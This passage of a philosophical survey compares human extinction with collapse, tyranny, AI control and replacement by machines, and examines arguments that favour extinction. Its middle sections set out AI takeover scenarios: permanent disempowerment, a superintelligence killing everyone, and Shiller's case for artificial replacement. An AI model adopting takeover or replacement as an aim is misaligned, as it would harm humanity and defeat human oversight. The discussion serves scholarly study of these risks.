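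If humanity's existence has value of its own, survival can be better than extinction even when total welfare is negative. If that value is 200 units, survival is better as long as there are more than 400 good lives, and if it is 300 units, more than 350. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose either figure. If defenders said instead that survival stops being better as soon as total welfare falls below zero, the value of humanity's existence could be at most 2 units, because replacing one good life with a bad one lowers the total by only that much.

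They could instead deny that the values are exactly comparable. Fanciullo borrows an example from Parfit, who thought neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. They weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein would not have made him greater than Bach. Extinction and a slightly bad future might be related in the same way, with neither better than the other. But if 1,000 bad lives are clearly worse than extinction, survival must become clearly worse at some point, and Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary.

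He accepts that there may be a correct answer that nobody knows, so his argument does not show that these views are false. People also often compare unlike things without an exact rate of exchange. The welfare aggregation view has some of the same difficulty, because we have to decide how much pleasure makes up for how much loneliness before we can call a life barely worth living. The missing figure is still a practical problem because, as Mogensen notes, even if we are confident that survival is good, how much priority to give it may depend on exactly how good it is.

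Fanciullo is more favourable to some of these views in a later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025). He distinguishes outright value views from conditional value views, on which humanity's existence has added value only if some condition holds. In 2024 he briefly considered one such condition, that the total welfare of future people not be negative. The later paper describes many different conditional views.

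Suppose that each good life adds one unit of value and each bad life subtracts one, and that humanity's existence adds another 200, but only when total welfare is at least zero. A future with 500 good lives and 500 bad ones is then worth 200. With 499 good and 501 bad, it is worth −2, and extinction is better. The added value can therefore be large without ever outweighing negative total welfare. Fanciullo concludes that many views on which humanity's existence has value only under certain conditions entirely avoid the objections to views on which it has value unconditionally.

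He acknowledges that conditional views still face a challenge. The sharp cut-off in the example is an obvious weakness, because changing one life by 2 units lowers the value of the future by 202. Making the added value shrink gradually as lives get worse would remove the jump, but then defenders would have to say how quickly it shrinks. They also need to explain why humanity's value for its own sake depends on welfare at all, since a great painting does not lose its value because its owners are unhappy.

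### A bleak but populated future

In one thought experiment, ten billion people are alive at any time for the next million years. They live on a ruined planet in constant pain. Their lives are each slightly not worth living and will never improve, but they still do research, keep up old customs and remember their ancestors. The only alternative is for humanity to die out peacefully by 2200. A second version differs only in that each life is barely worth living. The table shows whether each argument, taken alone, supports survival.

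| Reason for survival | Lives slightly not worth living | Lives barely worth living |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | No | Yes |
| Unfinished projects | Yes, while progress is possible | Yes, while progress is possible |
| Scheffler on what we value now | Probably not | Unclear |
| Frick on humanity's final value | Probably not | Unclear |
| Obligations to past people | No | Yes |
| Rational activity | Yes | Yes |
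| Added value if total welfare is not negative | No | Yes |

In the second version, Frick may favor survival less strongly than a supporter of the total view, who would see a huge amount of happiness in 10 billion people at a time living slightly good lives. Fanciullo quotes Frick's remark that humanity's value is a reason for it to survive in a flourishing state, not one in which it "grimly soldiers on". It is unclear whether people in constant pain could count as flourishing.

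Without a similar condition, Scheffler's argument would imply that people alive now could want the bleak future for their own sake, because it would give their work a point, even though their descendants would suffer. Scheffler avoids this by saying that we want future generations to live in conditions that help them flourish. Kaczmarek and Beard's condition is easier to meet, since lives only have to be worth living. In the first version, future lives are not worth living, so past sacrifices would not be worthwhile whether humanity survived or died out.

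Knutzen's argument still gives a reason to survive in the first version, because he does not make the value of progress depend on welfare. If completing science took another 500 years and people lived to 80, more than 60 billion people would have to live lives that were not worth living. Knutzen does not say how much weight the reason has, and he allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it. Someone who accepted his argument could therefore still decide that completing science was not worth that much suffering.

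## Extinction compared with collapse, tyranny, loss of control and replacement by machines

The ruined planet in that example is one of many futures in which humans survive but lose most of what they could have had. To compare such futures with extinction, we need a category that includes both and a way to measure how bad each is.

### How extinction became the yardstick

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A terminal outcome can leave people alive. Bostrom's examples include life imprisonment as well as death for one person, and permanent enslavement as well as genocide for a whole people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

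He divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

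A crunch could be quite pleasant, so Cremer and Kemp's objection to grouping a stagnant but happy future with extinction applies here too.

In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that gets locked in. It could be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). He doesn't mention posthumanity in these classes. His definition makes a dystopia nearly as bad as extinction, at least if extinction has a value of zero, but leaves open whether any real tyranny would be that bad.

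Greaves defines an existential catastrophe by comparison with premature extinction. She starts with the difference between the expected value of humanity's future and the value of the world if everyone died painlessly now. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large enough fraction of that difference. She suggests a threshold of 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague.

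Suppose the expected future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. At the 90% threshold, an event is an existential catastrophe only if it reduces the future's value to below 10. An event that reduces it to 40 qualifies at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

The yardstick gives odd results on an equivalence view, where painless extinction destroys nothing of value beyond the remaining years of people now alive. A war that killed 95% of them would destroy about 95% of that value, so it would qualify even if humanity fully recovered within a century. People who hold this view need another benchmark. For those who welcome extinction because humans harm other animals, Greaves suggests measuring a catastrophe by the value of human lives alone.

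### A takeover that might not last

We can measure a catastrophe by the loss that actually follows or by the loss we should expect when it happens. Suppose a dictator takes over the world and his regime seems certain to last. If only actual losses matter, nobody can yet know whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, and it will turn out not to have been one if the regime falls after 20 years. If expected losses matter, the takeover is an existential catastrophe from the start, and the regime's fall after 20 years would be extraordinarily lucky.

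In one of Greaves's examples, a worldwide dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship is worth 2, and a successful revolt would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98. The takeover has therefore destroyed about 97% of the expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold. If we count actual rather than expected losses, the takeover has a 99% chance of being one.

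Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected loss, partly because counting actual losses can give strange results. Suppose you help somebody across a road. The small delay changes when people meet and have children, and a century later someone born as a result becomes a permanent world dictator. Judged by actual losses, your help would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not a decisive objection, since it would give nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads. Expected loss avoids the problem because, as far as anyone could tell, helping was just as likely to prevent a tyranny as to cause one.

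A different problem is that expected losses depend on evidence, so learning about a past catastrophe can itself look like one. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still hopes for a revolution. Suppose they reasonably think there is an 80% chance of returning to a future worth 100 and a 20% chance that the dictatorship is permanent, which would be worth 0. Their expected value is 80. If they discover the truth, it falls to 0, even though the catastrophe had already happened. Greaves therefore asks how the future would go if the discovery were made, while holding fixed whatever had already happened. Since learning about the lock-in doesn't cause it, the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

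The 1% chance of a revolt is also a problem for definitions based on lost potential. If humanity's potential is the best future still possible, the dictatorship has not reduced it, because the revolt might succeed. Greaves argues that even extinction might not reduce it, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom.

In the example with the revolt, if the dictatorship's opponents raised the chance of success from 1% to 2%, they would add 0.98 units, nearly 1% of the value of a free future. Nobody could do anything comparable after extinction. The comparisons below assume that every state is permanent, which removes this difference.

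### Unrecoverable collapse

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord describes a catastrophe that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that people can only ever live as foragers. Suppose there would otherwise always have been 10 billion people, each with a life worth 50 units of wellbeing. After the catastrophe, there are always 10 million people, living at subsistence level with lives worth 20 units each. On the total view, each generation is then worth 200 million units instead of 500 billion, a loss of 99.96%. Even if the foragers were as happy as the people they replaced, the loss would be 99.9%, so almost all of the loss comes from the smaller population.

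Parfit's comparison assumed that the survivors would rebuild. If they can't, the comparison reverses, because the collapse accounts for 99.96% of the loss and killing the survivors adds only 0.04%.

The remaining 0.04% could still be worth a great deal. If the foragers live for 50 years on average and their way of life lasts a million years, there will be 20,000 generations of 10 million people, or 200 billion people, about 24 times as many as are alive today. A supporter of the total view could therefore think both that the collapse was nearly as bad as extinction and that protecting the survivors mattered more than anything else left to do.

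Views that value humanity for its own sake generally imply that a permanent collapse into foraging would be much less bad than extinction. The foragers would fall in love, raise children, make music and argue about the gods. *Homo sapiens* lived by foraging for most of its history, and it would be odd to say that humanity had no value until people took up farming. Frick's condition that humanity should flourish might be harder to meet, but foraging doesn't rule it out. Kaczmarek and Beard could add that past sacrifices were not wholly wasted, since future people would have lives worth living. But for Knutzen, who wants humanity to complete projects such as science, a permanent collapse might be almost as great a loss as extinction.

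On a person-affecting view, how bad a collapse is depends largely on how it happens. A collapse that kills 9.99 billion out of 10 billion people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, and the good lives of later foragers don't make up for the deaths. But if the population shrinks over several centuries because people have fewer children, those alive at the start may lose very little.

The total view can also treat a much milder decline as nearly equivalent to extinction. One possible catastrophe Greaves considers is extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner. Suppose the limit falls from 10 billion people to 1 billion, all as well off as before. Total wellbeing then falls by 90%, so on the total view this is nine tenths as bad as having nobody at all. Many people would find that hard to believe,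 because a billion people is about as many as were alive in 1800, and they could have cities, universities and orchestras.

### Worldwide tyranny

Ord told Fitch about "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has enslaved people and confined them to extremely limited lives. The table uses invented numbers to compare two tyrannies with the other futures.

| Permanent state | People in each generation | Wellbeing per person | Total per generation | Share of the free future's value lost |
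|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free civilisation | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion | 0% |
| Mild tyranny | 10 billion | 25 | 250 billion | 50% |
| Smaller population on a hotter Earth | 1 billion | 50 | 50 billion | 90% |
| Harsh tyranny | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion | 98% |
| Collapse to foraging | 10 million | 20 | 200 million | 99.96% |
| Extinction | 0 | – | 0 | 100% |

On the total view, the harsh tyranny is 50 times as good as the collapse because it contains a thousand times as many people. Most parents would probably rather their children grew up as foragers, with lives worth 20 units, than as slaves whose lives were barely worth living. A supporter of the total view has to say that the parents are right about what is best for their children, even though the tyranny is the better world.

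The harsh tyranny case also depends on the assumption that people's lives would be very bad. Subjects of real dictatorships have had friends, families and private jokes, and many have presumably been glad to be alive. A permanent regime of that kind might be closer to the mild tyranny in the table, which would be a terrible loss but still much better than extinction on the total view. If people's lives were not worth living, the tyranny would be worse than extinction, and a larger population would make it worse still.

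People alive when a harsh tyranny begins are only slightly better off than if they had died, since it leaves them with lives barely worth living. The comparison is more complicated for their descendants on person-affecting views. Thomas gives the example of a wide, hard view, on which future people's wellbeing matters whoever they turn out to be, but creating extra happy people adds nothing. On this view, tyranny leaves each of 10 billion people in every generation with 49 fewer units of wellbeing than in a free future, while extinction is no loss to later generations because it only prevents good lives from being added. If we measure both losses from the free future, as Greaves's yardstick does, a long tyranny is far worse than extinction. But if we compare the two directly, the tyranny is not worse for the people alive now, and later lives that are barely worth living don't count against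 it.

This is another example of the circular rankings that are a problem for such views. It also helps explain why someone might worry much more about permanent tyranny than about extinction. Greaves expects even people who don't think extinction is enormously bad to regard some totalitarian takeovers as existential catastrophes.

If humanity is valuable for its own sake, tyranny is better than extinction in one respect, because humanity still exists. But Finneron-Burns and Frick both want humanity to flourish, so on either account the harsh tyranny could be nearly as great a loss as extinction, even though it killed no one.

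### Survival under machines that have taken control

Ord told Fitch that humans might lose control of their future if AI systems came to outperform them at almost everything. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but whose survival depends largely on what humans do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls a permanent loss of control "human disempowerment". Humanity would have no meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and no realistic way to regain it, although people might still be alive and prosperous.

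People could permanently lose control to machines without a war or a hostile machine. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until nobody could take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. Disempowerment is permanent only if people can no longer replace the machines or change the arrangement.

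Suppose an AI controls the world permanently and looks after 10 billion people so well that their lives are worth 50 units each. If humanity would otherwise have stayed on Earth, nothing is lost on the total view. But free humans might have settled the Milky Way, and on the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, a settled galaxy without digital minds could support 10^25 lives per century, compared with 10^10 on Earth. If the AI keeps people on Earth and puts the rest of the galaxy to some worthless use, only one in 10^15 of those lives remains. On the total view, this comfortable world is then almost as great a loss as extinction, even though the people living in it may have nothing to complain about.

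On a person-affecting view, a future in which an AI has control and people live comfortably is much better than extinction, because people alive now keep their good lives. Whether they lose anything depends on whether control matters in itself. Most people have never had noticeable influence over where civilisation is heading, and a farmer in 1400 did not live badly for that reason alone. But people acting together have corrected terrible mistakes, such as legal slavery. If the AI had a slightly wrong idea of what was good for people, no later generation could correct it. People's comfort would also depend on the AI continuing to care about them, so this future could turn out worse than its first few centuries suggest.

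Someone who values humanity for its own sake could be satisfied if people under AI control still had families, friendships and art. But if flourishing includes governing ourselves, even a luxurious life under an AI might seem inadequate.

*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a forum post, orders twelve possible futures by its writer's personal preference. An AI takeover that benefits people comes seventh, followed by AI tyranny, a major catastrophe, the death of everyone and, last, two futures of suffering. One person's ranking is weak evidence about which outcomes are better, but it shows how much such comparisons depend on how the categories are defined. The category for everyone dying covers any fall in population of more than 99.9% over the century after an AI takeover. With today's population, that would include a world with 8 million survivors, although the writer expects the population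 to keep falling in most such cases. Someone who valued humanity for its own sake would have good reason to put that world in a separate category.

### Replacement by machines

Greaves can accept sentient, intelligent successors because, she says, what matters from an impartial point of view is that the long future contains many beings with high welfare.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in his 2017 article "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. He thought we may eventually be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than ours. If so, he concluded, we should bring about our own extinction so that those beings can use the planet's resources.

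Suppose that Earth can support either 10 billion humans with lives worth 50 units each or 10 billion machines with lives worth 80. Replacing the humans with machines gains 300 billion units in every generation. This argument doesn't require the total view. The gain also counts in full on a wide person-affecting view, as long as machines count as people, because the number of future individuals is the same either way and they are better off if they are machines. Only the harm to people alive now could outweigh the gain.

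That loss may be large. Machines might meet Scheffler's concern by continuing some of what people value, but many people also want children and grandchildren. For those who care about humanity out of kinship, happier machines would not replace it, just as a better-behaved child would not replace their own.

The case for replacement also depends on whether machines and people must compete for resources. If machines can live on Mars or around distant stars, people could create them without giving up Earth. On the total view, it might still be better to give the machines Earth as well, but the gain would be a much smaller share of the total value.

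### Would the successors have lives worth living?

There is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. A machine trained to talk like a person might describe joy and grief convincingly without feeling either. If we replaced ourselves with unconscious machines, they could run factories and write books, but on the total view their world would be worth no more than an empty one.

In the example, each machine's life is worth 80 units if the machine is conscious and 0 if not. Replacement then has a higher expected value than keeping humans only if the machines are more than 50/80 = 62.5% likely to be conscious. Conscious machines might also suffer. With a 70% chance of lives worth 80 units, a 20% chance of no consciousness and a 10% chance of lives worth −80, the expected value is 56 + 0 − 8 = 48 units, slightly less than the 50 units for a human life.

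If the same resources could support a hundred times as many machines as humans, and we again ignore the risk of suffering, replacement would have the higher expected value even if the machines were only 0.625% likely to be conscious. On the total view, we might then have to end humanity for the sake of beings that would almost certainly feel nothing. People who distrust gambles on tiny probabilities will also distrust this one.

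Even people who accept such gambles have a good reason to wait. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, taking another thousand years to find out whether machines can be conscious would delay the benefits by only 0.1% of that time, while replacing humans with unconscious machines would lose everything. Waiting would be a mistake only if humanity were likely to die out in the meantime or lose the ability to make good successors.

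Even if the machines that replaced us were conscious, their future might not be a good one. Suppose there were 10 billion machines that felt intense pleasure whenever they made a paperclip and cared about nothing else. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, their future could be better than ours on the total view. Someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship, knowledge or beauty would see it as a tremendous waste. Bostrom's category of "whimpers" includes a gradual version of this loss, in which a posthuman civilisation slowly changes until almost nothing we value is left. Each generation might fail to notice the loss because it would judge the changes by its own values.

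Unconscious machines might still create other beings with good lives, as Greaves noted, but their intelligence alone gives little reason to expect it. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

### If a superintelligence killed everyone

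Even excellent successors might come to power by killing everyone. Torres (2025) examines why extinction caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be bad. Torres doubts the danger is real but considers what would follow if it were.

On an equivalence view, which Torres favours with some qualifications, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how people die out. If an AI persuaded everyone with good arguments to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, whether that was bad would depend on whether a painless death harms the person who dies. A violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims. Torres adds that these victims might suffer in a way that people in other disasters do not, because they could not comfort one another by saying that it isn't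 the end of the world.

On a further-loss view, all three cases are terrible if the AI leaves nothing of value behind. If the AI is a worthy successor, the further loss may be small or even negative. Torres observes that if "human" is defined to include such successors, the killing would be something like a genocide rather than an extinction.

Suppose the AI kills 8.3 billion people, who would each have had another 25 units of wellbeing, and replaces them with the happier machines from the earlier example. The deaths remove about 208 billion units. The first generation of machines alone adds 300 billion more than the humans who would otherwise have lived. On the total view, if only the total matters, the AI has improved the world. Most people would conclude that it had no right to kill anyone, whatever it created afterwards. A supporter of the total view can agree, by accepting that it is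 sometimes wrong to bring about the better outcome. On an equivalence view, the machines' happiness does not make up for any of the deaths.

### The states side by side

The table compares each state with a violent extinction that kills everyone now alive and leaves no successors. "Near" means that the state involves 90% to 100% of the loss that extinction would. On the total view, the baseline for losses is a free civilisation of 10 billion people who stay on Earth. The person-affecting column compares each state directly with extinction and gives no weight to creating extra happy people. The last column assumes that humanity has value for its own sake only while it includes human beings who can flourish to some degree.

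| Permanent state | Total view | Person-affecting view | Value of humanity in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to foraging that kills 99.9% of people | Near | Near | Better |
| Mild tyranny | Better | Better | Better |
| Harsh tyranny, with lives barely worth living | Near | Near | Near |
| Tyranny with lives not worth living | Worse | Worse | Near |
| AI control, with people living well | Better | Better | Better |
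| Happy, conscious machines that killed everyone | Better | Near | Near |
| Happy, conscious machines after humanity chose to have no children | Better | Better | Near |
| Unconscious machines that killed everyone | Near | Near | Near |

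## Futures worse than extinction, and views that favour extinction

On the total view, if extinction is worth 0, any lasting future with more bad in it than good is worse than extinction. One example is a permanent tyranny whose subjects have lives not worth living. If each generation has 10 billion people whose lives are worth −5 units each, it subtracts 50 billion units, so the total gets worse the longer humanity survives. On this view, preventing extinction is worthwhile only if the futures it makes possible are good on balance. Parfit considered in 2011 whether they would be. Mogensen reports that Parfit leaned towards yes, but claimed only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

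### Suffering on a vast scale

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. An s-risk that comes true need not be worse than extinction, because a settled galaxy could contain a million times today's suffering and even more happiness. The worst cases are those in which suffering outweighs happiness.

People who study s-risks worry most about suffering that nobody intends. Their usual example is factory farming, where farmers want cheap meat and the animals suffer as a side effect. Conscious software could suffer in the same way if its owners saw it only as a tool. The economist Robin Hanson has described a possible economy of minds copied from human brains, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. If their lives were bad, easy copying could create more suffering in a day than in all of history so far.

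A sadistic ruler with permanent power might also cause suffering on purpose, as might rival machines that threatened to torture whatever their opponents cared about. Settlers could also spread suffering by taking wild animals to other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, note that most small animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early and painfully. The same could happen on every planet where settlers established a biosphere.

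### The break-even point

Suppose humanity's survival brings a 50% chance of a future worth +1, a 1% chance of one worth −*k*, and a 49% chance of one worth 0, the same as extinction. The expected value of survival is 0.5 − 0.01 × *k*, so survival is better than extinction only if *k* is below 50. The limit rises to 500 if the chance of the bad future is 0.1%, and falls to 5 if it is 10%.

Whether a bad future could be 50 times as bad as a good one is good depends on how people would use their resources. If a good civilisation devoted everything to happiness and a bad one devoted everything to pain, the ratio *k* might be close to 1. But free people might spend most of a galaxy's energy on things that make nobody happier, and achieve only 1% of the possible happiness. If a sadist used the same galaxy efficiently to cause pain, *k* would be about 100.

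It also matters whether the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure. In humans it seems to be, and *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an evolutionary reason. An animal can be killed within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. Natural selection therefore favoured intense pain from injury more strongly than intense pleasure from success. Minds that did not evolve this way might be capable of joy as intense as the worst human pain.

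Many people think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Giving suffering extra weight makes the bad future worse and the good future less good, since the good future will also contain some suffering. In the next table, the good future has 1.2 units of happiness and 0.2 units of suffering, and the bad one has *k* units of suffering and no happiness.

| Weight on suffering | Value of the good future | Survival is better only if *k* is below |
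|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | Never better |

Doubling the weight cuts the limit by more than half. At a weight of 6, even a future that most people would welcome is no better than one with nobody in it.

Negative utilitarians go further and count only suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, because anyone left alive would suffer at some point. Mogensen points out that this objection overlooks animals. An engineered disease that wiped out humans, for example, would probably spare distantly related species, which would go on suffering. A less extreme view holds that some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that even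 this view need not make human extinction desirable all things considered, since people who hold it can also hold other principles about what is good.

### If goodness has a limit and badness does not

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Suppose you could have this future for certain, or gamble on a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Few people would gamble, however good the better future was. If it is right to refuse, no future is a thousand times as good as this one, which suggests that goodness has an upper limit and this utopia is fairly near it.

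Badness does not seem to have a similar limit. In one thought experiment, torturers have turned the whole solar system over to causing agony, and we can replace this future with a gamble between a painless end to civilisation and a hell with ten times as many victims. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of that hell is below 10%. If badness had a limit and the first hell were already close to it, the larger hell would be only slightly worse, and we should take the gamble even if the larger hell were very likely, which is hard to accept.

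Together, these two judgments have the disturbing consequence that a tiny chance of widespread torture can outweigh a guaranteed utopia. About 10^22 star systems are within humanity's reach. Suppose goodness has an upper limit of 1 and one star system full of torture has a value of −1. Filling every reachable system with torture would then have a value of −10^22. A one in 10^22 chance of that would cancel the value of a guaranteed utopia, and any greater chance would make the expected value of survival negative.

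Forethought does not recommend extinction on these grounds. Its essay presents the result as a problem for people who use an upper limit on goodness to argue that almost any surviving civilisation would be close to the best possible one. They can drop the limit, which makes the best futures vastly better and able to balance the worst. They could also refuse to let such tiny probabilities decide anything, but this is not enough on its own, because the problem also arises at probabilities that are not tiny. With the same numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of torture across a thousand star systems also cancels the utopia.

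### The case for preventing extinction anyway

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the future might be terrible but conclude that reducing extinction risk is still positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their results. They assume that happy lives add value and that most of the value at stake lies in futures where humanity settles space.

It is unclear whether today's world is good on balance, and their case does not rest on it. Surveys suggest that most people are content with their lives, but farmed land animals outnumber people by three or four to one and probably have lives that are bad on balance. Wild vertebrates outnumber people by about 10,000 to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a civilisation like ours spreading through space. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that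 number, and nobody knows which method, if either, is right. A human has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so a human counts for about 1,200 mice on the first method and about 35 on the second.

They put more weight on what future people will want. Powerful technology will help people get what they want, which will probably be things we also value or consider neutral. They are much less likely to value exactly what we consider bad, so a future shaped by their wishes should contain more good than bad.

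Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that if humans died out, another species from Earth, aliens or an AI that humans had lost control of might settle the same stars, and might treat other beings worse than humans would. Humans might also be able to relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Much of the work that prevents extinction also prevents smaller disasters and promotes cooperation between countries, which improves the futures in which humanity survives.

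People who favour extinction are largely unpersuaded by the argument that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide later whether to spread into space or stop. In most of the worst futures, cruel or indifferent agents are in charge, and they would make that decision worse than we would.

Critics can doubt that good intentions will lead to good results. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, yet demand for cheap meat has made billions of them miserable. Future people who are indifferent to the feelings of their software could cause far more suffering without valuing any of it. People who doubt that new happy lives make the world better can object even before this step, since they think settling space could lose much and gain little. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that a future with a much better balance of happiness and suffering than today's may still look undesirable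 to someone who cares mainly about suffering. Such a person could still support work on peace and cooperation to improve the future rather than to make humanity more likely to survive.

### Aversion to risk

In an expected value calculation, a 1% chance of disaster counts exactly a hundredth as much as a certain disaster. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) examines what follows if we may give bad outcomes more weight than that.

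One of his examples is a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, at 50, but it seems rational to prefer the first. A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows this. To find the weight of the best outcome, we raise its probability to some power, such as 1.5. For the worst outcome, we raise the chance of doing better to the same power and subtract the result from 1. Seeing 100 species then gets a weight of 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35, so the gamble is worth about 35 species to Sheila, less than the certain 49.

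Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of extremely happy human life, and the probabilities are illustrative. The last column uses the power of 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a risk-averse person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
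| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

By expected value, the very happy future adds 100 trillion units and the miserable one subtracts only 1 trillion, so preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile. With the risk-averse weights, the very happy future adds about 0.3 trillion and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 trillion. With these weights, a moderately risk-averse person should give money to an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity rather than to one that prevents extinction.

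Changing the chance of near-term extinction, even to Ord's one in six, doesn't alter this ranking. The values assigned to the possible futures matter more. At the same level of risk aversion, preventing extinction ranks higher if art, knowledge and other achievements make the very happy future more than about 2.5 times as good without making the miserable one any worse.

Pettigrew also suggests that people who aren't risk-averse may have to choose as if they were. Suppose a climber leads a roped group up a dangerous slope and can't consult the others. If three of the eight would rather turn back, she should probably turn back, even though most would go on. Future people are likely to be risk-averse too, so perhaps we should be cautious on their behalf. Pettigrew remains agnostic about the conclusion that we should hasten extinction, and he expects many readers to treat it as proof that one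 of the assumptions is wrong.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply by saying that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also argue that we can't defer to future people's attitudes to risk when our choices determine who those people will be. For example, a woman who becomes a mother in her twenties might have a cautious child with equal chances of a very happy or a very unhappy life. If she waited until her thirties, she would have a different, adventurous child who would certainly have a fairly good life. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the adventurous child's attitude favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

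Their most practical objection is that even someone determined to avoid a miserable future has a better option than extinction. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to replace some of the chance of a miserable future with a chance of a mediocre or happy one than with a chance of extinction. Working against permanent tyranny or factory farming makes the first kind of change. Pettigrew's choice between two charities leaves out that option, although he also considers versions of both that spend some of their money on improving futures in which humanity survives. Which of these versions ranks higher depends on how risk-averse the donor is.

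Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that Buchak's theory can have strange implications about extinction. Imagine two planets whose civilisations will both become utopias, worth 100 each, or both become hells, worth −100 each. The chance of hell is 30%. A risk-averse humanity that squares the 70% chance of utopia gives utopia a weight of 0.49 and hell a weight of 0.51. The gamble on one planet is then worth 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2, so humanity would rather die out. It can die out now, which leaves the gamble on the other planet, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of preventing civilisation there as well. Waiting can only remove a gamble with negative value. Yet under the theory waiting is worth −15.5 and dying out now is worth −2, because the extra middling outcome lowers the weight of the best outcome more than that of the worst.

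### Benatar on pain and pleasure

The philosopher David Benatar reaches a much stronger conclusion without any forecast of the future. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that coming into existence is always a net harm, and that it would be better if there were no more people or any other conscious life. His argument starts from a difference between pain and pleasure:

1. If someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good.
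2. If someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it.
3. The absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it.
4. So existing has disadvantages compared with never existing, and no advantages.

Benatar's view explains some common reactions. Most people are glad that a couple did not have a child who would have suffered terribly, but few are sad about the happy children that other couples never had. Because every life contains some pain, the view also implies, startlingly, that no life is worth starting, even one with eighty joyful years and a single toothache.

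Some critics reject the third step, but Mogensen's reply works even if we accept all of Benatar's claims about what is good and bad. Benatar must also assume that a bad feature and a neutral feature always add up to something bad. Suppose a person's life has two mildly pleasant periods, at +1 each. Benatar says that a life without any pain is no worse than never existing. Suppose the same person could instead have a wonderful first period, at +5, and a slightly painful second one, at −1. This life seems clearly better, with a total of 4 rather than 2. It would be very odd if it were worse than never existing when the duller life was not. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to accept a little pain in exchange for greater happiness.

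Mogensen makes the same objection to the claim that the Asymmetry favours extinction, since that claim also assumes that happy lives, if neutral, can't offset miserable ones. But his objection doesn't show that survival is better. If the neutrality of happy lives can cancel something bad, it can also cancel something good, such as the value of humanity's achievements. A defender of the Asymmetry may therefore end up believing neither that extinction is better than survival nor that it is worse.

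### Harm to animals

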